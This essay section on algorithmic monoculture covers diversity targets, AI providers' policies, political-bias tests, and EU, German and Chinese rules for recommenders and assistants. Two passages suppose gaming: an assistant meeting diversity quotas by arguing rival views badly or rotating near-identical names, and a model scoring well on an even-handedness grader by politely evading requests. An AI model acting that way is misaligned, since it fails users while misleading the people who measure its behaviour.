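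Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model, for any candidates and evaluators, some level of algorithm accuracy creates this trap. The range of accuracy levels that do so can be narrow. In this example, it runs from about 2.13 to 2.31, and above that the algorithm is accurate enough to benefit both firms.

The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, because the next name on the list is as good a choice as a fresh ranking would give. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that losses like these could go unnoticed for a long time.

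Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set a limit on the damage (this is Robert Kleinberg, while the earlier paper is by Jon). They showed that the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one that self-interested firms settle on, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof divides the people hired in the best arrangement into two groups:

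1. Some are people whom an earlier firm has already taken in the self-interested arrangement. If they account for at least half the value, that half is already in the self-interested total.
2. The rest are still available when their firm's turn comes. If they account for more than half the value, firms could get at least that much, on average, by switching to the advice they use in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting that much in total.

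This limit holds only if no candidate has a negative value and every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source's bias is unlimited, the loss can also be unlimited. Even with the limit, firms could lose half the possible value in the worst case. In the example above, the best arrangement, with one firm using the algorithm and the other its own evaluator, is only about 2% better than both using the algorithm.

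### Whether the model fits assistants

The model fits best when people compete for the same thing. Two bakeries in one town can't both benefit from the same name, and two researchers gain less if an assistant sends them to the same problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that monoculture could also cause people to overlook potential hit songs and budding entrepreneurs. But the model doesn't fit a request to explain photosynthesis, because an explanation is just as useful to a student when other students get the same one.

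It also assumes that everyone who uses the algorithm gets an identical ranking. Assistants sample each answer separately, so their users get similar answers more often than identical ones. The model also gives every candidate one true value, but people who ask for a novel to read have different tastes.

The loss in the hiring example comes from the assumption that every firm gets the same ranking. If the vendor instead drew a new ranking for each firm at the same accuracy, one of the firms would hire the outstanding candidate 90.4% of the time, more often than in any of the arrangements above. This is the strongest argument for a diversity target, since the extra variety doesn't reduce accuracy. But the gain would probably be smaller with a real assistant. Many of its mistakes come from its training, so an assistant that undervalues an unusual candidate in one answer will tend to do so in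 the next.

### Objections to a target

A company that sets a diversity target has to decide which differences count. If an assistant writes a thousand stories about nurses, the plots could all differ while every nurse is a woman, and a target for plots would miss this. The choice of differences may also reflect the perspectives of the people who make it. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, notes that this may happen with the principles companies write for their models, since specific groups of people write them. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* proposes a framework in which the people affected can specify their own context and values. That would give them more say, but different groups would still disagree, and someone would have to choose between them.

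More variety can also mean more errors. A model that always gives the one correct answer to a question scores 1 on Wright and colleagues' measure of distinct claims, while a model that gives a false answer half the time scores 2. A target for the number of views in each answer could similarly make a view with almost no evidence look like a serious alternative.

Users may also want the best answer. Someone with chest pain shouldn't get less reliable advice because thousands of others have already received the standard advice. Even when choosing a novel, a paying customer could reasonably object to getting the second-best recommendation for the benefit of strangers. This objection is weaker when several answers are equally good, since varying them doesn't give any user a worse answer.

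Finally, a company can meet a target without achieving its purpose. NU.nl set a topic quota to broaden what people read, but the quota filled lists with topics that many readers didn't want, and they clicked less. By contrast, Grün (2023), in a presentation on recommendations at the German public broadcaster ZDF, reported that "mechanical diversity", such as randomness or forcing in different programmes, helped ZDF's business measures. But neither clicks nor business measures can show whether people discovered something they valued.

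An assistant's provider could satisfy quotas just as mechanically. If every political answer had to include three views, the assistant could argue one well and the other two badly. If no bakery name could go to more than a third of users, it could rotate among "Golden Crust", "The Golden Crust" and "Golden Crust Bakery". If the targets used embeddings, a change in text length could also be mistaken for a change in variety.

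### Narrower targets and published measures

A provider could avoid some of these problems by limiting a target to questions without one right answer, such as requests for names, stories or gift ideas, and excluding requests for dosages or dates. But the requests that are easiest to identify as open-ended are often the ones where sameness matters least. Sameness would matter more if millions of people got the same ideas for reducing poverty, but a target would be harder to apply there because people disagree about which ideas are reasonable.

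Using several measures would make a target harder to game. The three versions of "Golden Crust" would count as different names in a test for exact matches, but not in one that groups names by their main idea. A company could report the number of viewpoints in an answer, the variety among repeated answers and the similarity of different users' answers, along with error rates and satisfaction. It would then have to disclose when an increase in variety came with more mistakes.

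The company could also publish these measures without promising to reach a particular level. Nobody knows what the right level is, and researchers who design measures for news recommenders have warned that more variety isn't always better. Publication would let outsiders follow changes over time and compare companies that use the same test. Companies would still face some pressure to manipulate their scores, because journalists and customers would rank them, and they might publish only the results that favour them. An outside group could reduce selective publication by choosing the questions and running the test itself.

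For now, publishing diversity measurements is easier to justify than setting a target. The measurements would help researchers find out how much assistants make people's reading more alike, which they need to know before anyone can set a sensible target.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The company released the current version on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

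Human agency is probably the closest of these to a commitment to diversity, since it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But an assistant could strengthen that ability by giving everyone the same clear, balanced answer. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance and explained how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person wants. These changes could make answers differ more between users, although that isn't their stated purpose.

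Earlier rules were mostly about balance. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two: to assume an objective point of view, and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with the previous one and considered them similar in philosophy and practice.

In its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms where possible and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Businesses that build on Claude can switch off the balanced default, for instance to let users practise debating against a one-sided opponent. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

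#### Tests of political even-handedness

Both companies test their models for political bias. Anthropic gives models pairs of prompts on the same subject, one leaning left and the other right, and compares the replies. The test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* reports that the test used 1,350 paired prompts and that Anthropic released the method for others to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

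These results came out while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), so Anthropic had a political reason to publicize them. Anthropic admitted that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

A Claude model graded the replies, and Anthropic checked its grading by having GPT-5 also grade 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply seemed neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A model could score well with such a grader by politely evading requests, so even-handedness scores can be gamed too.

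OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that combines realistic prompts with several measures of bias. The company began with English conversations in the United States and found early signs that the main kinds of bias were similar elsewhere. It left out answers that involve web search, so the test doesn't cover how an assistant selects and summarizes sources.

An assistant that gave every user the same balanced answer, word for word, could get a perfect score on either test. The tests also cover only a small part of what people read from assistants. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations over one week found that politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%.

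### Public broadcasters

Public broadcasters have more experience turning a general commitment to variety into numbers. *Public service online offerings and internet-specific design tools*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes a 2019 plan in which ZDF committed to balancing information, education, culture and entertainment in its personalization. *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022) also lists diversity, fairness and transparency among the values that ZDF wants its video recommendations to serve.

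Grün's presentation lists coverage among the measures ZDF uses to check its recommender against this remit. Coverage usually means the share of a catalogue that the system recommends. Grün also reported that people were watching a much larger number of different items, including more niche content. Unlike an even-handedness score, these results describe the whole audience. But coverage is as easy to inflate as a count of different articles, because it can increase even if most viewers still get the same programmes.

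Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested several recommenders on live users at ARD, another German public broadcaster. A method that recommends items similar to those a person has already watched did best on both engagement and measures of public value, although tests on stored data had suggested that a more complex method, a modern neural network, might make the most accurate predictions. Among the methods it tried, ARD didn't have to choose between engagement and public value. The researchers also released the platform's usage data so others can apply their own measures.

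Assistant providers could copy this openness more easily than the measures, because an assistant has no fixed catalogue to cover. Public broadcasters also have a remit to serve everyone. Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025) write in *Public service algorithms* that the move to video on demand makes it harder for these broadcasters to fulfil principles such as universality and diversity. A private company has no comparable remit that defines which differences matter.

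### Commitments about sameness between users

In its constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to favour approaches that help people reason well and don't lead to "a homogenization of views". Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks to a very large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

This aim goes further than political balance, but it concerns people's views, so it may not cover stories, names or writing style. It also has no measure or target level. OpenAI's five values, as Newsroom America summarizes them, don't include a comparable aim.

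Another idea in the constitution could help Anthropic put its commitment into practice. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to treat its reply as a policy for all of them. This exercise is mainly used to decide how to handle requests that a few people might misuse. It would work equally well for a request for a metaphor about time. Comparing time to a river is a good answer for one person, but as a policy it gives all 1,000 the same metaphor. If ten metaphors were equally good, a better policy might be to give each to about 100 people.

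Anthropic has also published a measure without setting a target for it. *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations and placed the values in Claude's replies on four scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour, to compare Claude models and languages. The comparison shows whether French speakers tend to get warmer replies than English speakers, for example, but not whether two French speakers with the same question get the same advice.

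Anthropic or OpenAI could use similar data to compare random pairs of users, as in the trials suggested earlier. For each kind of open-ended question, they could publish how often both users got the same main suggestion. They could also publish the error rate, so that readers could tell useful variety from mistakes.

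## Diversity rules for recommenders and assistants in law

Governments can require diversity measures that companies could otherwise drop. They have regulated variety in broadcasting for decades, and some now apply similar rules to recommenders and assistants. The weakest rules require companies to explain their systems, while the strongest specify what they must show. Most cover what companies offer or disclose, and there is little evidence that they have changed what people read or watch. None of the main rules limits how much different people's feeds or answers may overlap.

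### Disclosure and user choice

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, puts its strictest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* quotes the act's two articles on recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. If users can change those parameters, the control must be easy to reach. Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means automatically analysing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

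Neither article requires variety. A platform can comply with Article 27 by explaining that it ranks posts by predicted clicks. Article 38 could make people's feeds more alike, because the obvious ways to rank items without personal data are by date and by popularity. In the Spotify podcast trial, listeners who got a list of popular podcasts listened to more similar podcasts than those who got personalized suggestions. That list still varied by age, gender and country, which a list made without profiling might not.

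Few people may use a feed without profiling if it's hard to find. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that YouTube makes this option counter-intuitive and difficult to access. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it, because the apps kept switching them back.

A trial during the 2020 US election gives some idea of what happens when people do switch feeds. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more content from politically mixed sources, but also more untrustworthy content. Switching feeds can therefore change what people consume,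 although the researchers assigned the chronological feed, and people who choose it may react differently.

### Duties to assess risks

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large services to assess the "systemic risks" they create, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. One of the listed risks is harm to "the freedom and pluralism of the media". Article 35 requires the services to reduce the risks they find.

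Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest EU law comes to a general duty about variety, but it gives companies a lot of freedom in deciding what to measure. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, notes that the DSA doesn't expressly define systemic risk. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) criticizes the values that companies must protect as vaguely defined and contestable. A company could report that its recommender covers hundreds of news outlets without mentioning that nearly all the reading goes to five of them. Article 34 also doesn't require companies to run a trial to find out whether a change to the service affected what people consumed.

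The duty covers only some kinds of sameness. Media pluralism is about journalism and public debate, so a company could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to check whether its assistant gives everyone the same short story or bakery name.

### Media pluralism law

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, mainly protects news organisations. According to a summary by die medienanstalten, Germany's state media authorities, it sets procedures that large platforms must follow before they remove media content. Article 20, which applies from May 2027, will let people change the default settings on devices and interfaces such as a smart television's home screen. Neither provision regulates how platforms rank news.

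Germany's Interstate Media Treaty goes further and covers "media intermediaries", services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other people's journalism without combining it into an offering of their own. Article 93 requires them to disclose how they select and rank content. Under Article 94, intermediaries with a particularly strong influence on whether people see journalistic content may not discriminate against it.

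A statute on media intermediaries has applied since January 2025. Users must be able to reach the information about ranking in no more than two clicks and without logging in (Etteldorf, 2025, *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into force*). An intermediary discriminates if it departs from its usual ranking criteria for certain providers without an objective reason.

Suppose a search engine ranks every article by predicted clicks, and a small regional newspaper never reaches the first page. The search engine probably hasn't discriminated, because it treated the newspaper like every other publisher. It would be discriminating if it used a special rule to push that newspaper down without an objective reason. The ban therefore protects publishers from unequal treatment, but it would allow a search engine to send every reader to the same three outlets.

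The German states are now revising the treaty. Meese (2025), in *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*, lists diversity of opinion among the aims of the reform. The Senat von Berlin submitted the text, *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), to Berlin's parliament in August. According to the legal newsletter IRIS, the revision keeps the ban on discrimination.

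### Quotas and prominence

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, revised in 2018, requires streaming services to devote at least 30% of their catalogues to European works and to give those works prominence. Services with few viewers or low turnover are exempt. SKW Schwarz's *Whitepaper Interstate Media Treaty* describes the German version, in which a service highlights European productions in a special section.

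A quota for a catalogue is easy to check, but a service can meet it without changing what anyone watches. A service with 1,000 titles, 200 of them European, could reach 30% by adding 143 European titles, perhaps cheap ones that hardly anyone plays, or by removing 334 non-European titles, which would leave viewers with less choice. Even at 30%, if each European title gets a quarter as much viewing as each of the others, European works account for less than 10% of viewing.

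Prominence is likely to matter more. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2021), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, estimated that a place on the Spotify playlist Today's Top Hits gave a song almost 20 million more streams. The song was already available to every Spotify user, so the increase came from showing it to people. But a playlist with millions of followers is much more visible than a special section that viewers have to look for, and the estimate doesn't show how well the EU's rule works. A very effective prominence rule could also make people's viewing more alike if every service promoted the same few European hits.

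Canada's Online Streaming Act, which became law in April 2023, deals with prominence more directly. It lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, set conditions on how easily people can discover Canadian programmes, but forbids the regulator to require a specific algorithm. The CRTC's first major order under the Act, in June 2024, required large foreign streaming services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue into funds for Canadian content. Companies challenged the order in court. Payments like these can increase the supply of Canadian programmes, but whether people watch them still depends largely on how services present them.

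### China's rules on narrow feeds

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, regulate the feed itself. They ban algorithms that lead users into addiction and require companies to let users switch off personalization. They also encourage companies to remove duplicates and spread similar items out, as many re-rankers do.

From November 2024 to February 2025, four Chinese agencies ran a campaign against several abuses of algorithms. One target was "information cocoons", a term similar in meaning to "filter bubbles". The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined "information cocoons" in 2006. The agencies told platforms to build mechanisms against them, make recommendations more varied and stop pushing highly similar content to keep users hooked.

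No published study seems to compare what people watched before and after the campaign. Its effect isn't obvious, because interventions in feeds can have unexpected results. When one large Chinese platform promoted clips telling people to go to sleep, night-time use rose.

The provisions also require companies to promote "mainstream" values and to show content that fits those values in prominent places, such as home pages and lists of popular searches. A user whose feed was all football might now see football, science and approved news. If everyone gets the same approved news, each person's feed becomes more varied but also more like other people's, as when the editor in the earlier example sent all four readers the same mixed list.

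### Which rules reach assistants

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the extra duties apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, which ChatGPT can now do. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU.

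But many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it's unclear how far the duties extend to those conversations. Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might have to assess how ChatGPT summarizes news it finds online but not how it discusses the same subject without searching, a difference users may not notice.

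Treating ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform also affects which articles apply. The law firm Freshfields notes that Article 27 doesn't require search engines to explain their recommenders in their terms and conditions, but that they do have to offer an option without profiling. It's not obvious what that option means for an assistant, which writes an answer instead of ranking a list. Switching off its memory of earlier conversations would remove personal data, but would also remove one reason for different people to get different answers.

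German law has a similar difficulty. Oster and Busch (2026), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for the state media authorities, conclude that an AI answer is usually the provider's own content, because the system condenses and mixes its sources. The rules for intermediaries can still apply to the links under the answer, because these lead to other people's content. The ban on discrimination would then protect a newspaper's place among the links but not in the text. Since people rarely click those links, the text probably has more influence on what they learn.

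Oster and Busch propose a new legal category for AI search engines, with duties to safeguard diversity. Providers would have to name and link to their sources, disclose how they select them, avoid discriminating against journalism and make especially trustworthy sources easy to find. These duties could widen the range of sources behind an answer, but a provider could meet all of them and still give everyone who asks the same question the same summary.

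The EU's AI Act applies more directly to assistants, but it isn't about variety. Oster and Busch list its main requirements for AI search. Companies must disclose certain AI-generated content, and developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These summaries might show that several models were trained on similar sources, but they can't show how similar the models' answers are. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks. The Act defines these broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole, so homogenization could conceivably count, though the Act doesn't mention it.

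| Rule | Does it reach assistants? |
| --- | --- |
| DSA, Article 27 | No, if the assistant is a search engine |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 38 | ChatGPT's search function by January 2027; the chat function is uncertain |
| Media Freedom Act, rules on removing media content | Not ChatGPT, because they apply to very large platforms |
| Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, Articles 93 and 94 | The links, but probably not the text of the answer |
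| EU 30% quota | No, it covers video catalogues |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but with no requirement for variety |
| China's 2022 provisions | Yes, since they cover algorithms that generate content |

### What regulators have said about AI answers

European regulators have concentrated on Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer a query on the search page. Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, examined both after newspaper publishers complained in October 2025. It asked the Commission to assess them under Articles 27, 34 and 35 of the DSA (*Delibera n. 104/26/CONS*, 2026). Germany's DSA coordinator has made a similar request.

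AGCOM argues that Google's answers could harm pluralism in two ways. People who get an answer from Google have less reason to visit the site it came from, so publishers lose advertising income, which could reduce what journalists produce in the long run. Smaller publishers could also disappear from the answers altogether, along with minority views of current events, which would immediately narrow what people read.

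Google replied that both features choose sources by the same standards of relevance and quality as ordinary search, and that they help people find content they would otherwise have missed. It also said that the features are part of Google Search, not separate services. That argument may not help Google, because Google Search is already a very large search engine with a duty to assess its risks. AGCOM decided that Google's replies did not remove its concerns about pluralism. AGCOM's reliance on Article 27 looks weaker if Freshfields is right that the article's main duty doesn't apply to search engines.

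British authorities have been more cautious. *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper from the communications regulator Ofcom, covers the challenges AI search poses for consumers and public service media. It isn't formal guidance, and it doesn't determine whether any particular AI search tool is a regulated search service under the Online Safety Act. The government has also proposed leaving news aggregators and other online intermediaries out of its updated media ownership rules. In *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee was disappointed that the government hadn't sought a wider update.

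A merger rule that counts newspapers and broadcasters wouldn't detect an AI assistant leaving out a major news source. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that in a test by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the UK's most widely used news source, when answering news questions. This may be because publishers can block AI companies from collecting their pages.

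Competition authorities are examining how AI summaries affect publishers. DW reported that the Commission is investigating whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers whose content appears in the summaries. *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a British proposal that publishers should be able to keep their content out of the summaries without losing their place in ordinary results. By September, the Commission was asking publishers whether Google's opt-out was useful (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

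An opt-out gives publishers more bargaining power, but it could make the answers less varied. If the best-known newspapers withdrew, the summaries would have to rely on the remaining sources, so competition law can make the terms fairer without making people's reading more diverse.

### Exposure diversity as a policy aim

Most of these rules regulate supply. In 1999 the media scholar Philip Napoli distinguished source and content diversity from exposure diversity, the variety people actually encounter. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, has argued since the early 2010s that exposure diversity should be a policy aim in its own right.

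Helberger starts from the usual democratic reason for regulating the media, that citizens should come across different views. When there were only a few channels, a government could assume that varied supply led to varied exposure. That assumption fails when people have more to choose from than they could read and an algorithm selects much of what they see. Policymakers should therefore also consider what reaches people. The state can make varied content easier to find and give people more control over their recommendations without prescribing what they read. Helberger also helped develop the measures for news recommenders that have different goals under different theories of democracy.

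The argument is even stronger for assistants. People can still find a newspaper that a recommender never shows them, but a view that an assistant leaves out may never appear as text. A 30% quota also can't be applied to a system without a catalogue, because there is no fixed set of items to take a percentage of.

Germany's Constitutional Court has reasoned similarly, warning that services which tailor content to users' preferences reinforce like-minded opinions and aren't aimed at diversity (quoted in Media Ownership Monitor, 2025). But experiments that changed people's feeds have had little effect on their attitudes. The case for exposure diversity therefore has to rest on the value of knowing what other people think, even if nobody changes their mind, rather than on the claim that it will reduce polarization.

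Exposure diversity usually refers to the variety in what one person encounters. Pursuing it can therefore make different people's reading more alike, as the POPROX newsletters almost certainly did. A policy meant to prevent homogenization would need to aim separately for diversity between people.

### Free speech and state influence

In the United States, a law that required a platform to vary its feed would probably be unconstitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court reasoned that compiling a feed from other people's posts can be expression, and that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave, which describes many recommenders fairly well.

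European law leaves more room for regulation but still limits it. Oster and Busch argue that AI systems have no fundamental rights, but that the companies running them have a right to do business and, in principle, to communicate. A diversity rule would therefore have to be proportionate to its purpose. Proportionality is easier to show for a duty to name sources than for a duty to include three views in every answer.

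A government could also use the rule to promote its own views. Someone has to decide which views count towards the required mix, and the government has an interest in the result. China's provisions, for example, require both variety and approved content.

President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour. Suppliers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions and test results.

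The order applies only to what the government buys, so it's less intrusive than a rule for every assistant. But a company that sells one model to everybody may adjust it for all its users to keep a federal contract. The order also promotes neutrality rather than variety. A model that gave every official the same neutral answer would comply, and if several suppliers tuned their models to the same idea of neutrality, the models could become more alike.

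### Audits and data access

Regulators can require evidence without deciding how varied answers should be. The DSA already makes very large services pay for independent audits every year. Auditors can check whether a company carried out its risk assessment, but they have little to compare the results with because there is no agreed measure of variety.

Outside researchers could help to develop one. Article 40(4) of the DSA lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. The researcher applies to a national coordinator, which checks the request and passes it to the company, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains. Article 40(12) lets other researchers, including those at nonprofits, get data that is publicly accessible on the service. This public data is less useful for studying an assistant than a social network, because most conversations with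 an assistant are private.

The system is still new. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism* describes one of the first requests, which the campaign group made in October 2025 after a 20-month delay in the rules. The group asked the German coordinator for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google's page. Italy's coordinator, AGCOM, received no requests from Italian researchers in 2025. ChatGPT's designation will let researchers ask OpenAI for data too.

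AlgorithmWatch's question is about publishers' traffic. To study homogenization, researchers could ask for the comparison of random pairs of users described earlier, limited to questions about public affairs. They wouldn't need to see the conversations if the company ran the comparison under an auditor's supervision. With 10,000 separate pairs, the margin of error would be at most about one percentage point.

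Publishing a number doesn't require a company to improve it, and a company may contest or delay a request for data. The DSA limits data access to research on systemic risks in the EU, so studies of news and politics are much more likely to qualify than studies of fiction or gift ideas.

Even so, it's a better starting point than a legal quota, because a quota would have to specify a measure and the common ones aren't reliable enough yet. If several years of comparisons showed that people were getting the same one-sided account of public affairs, the Commission could act under Article 35, which already requires very large services to reduce the risks they create.
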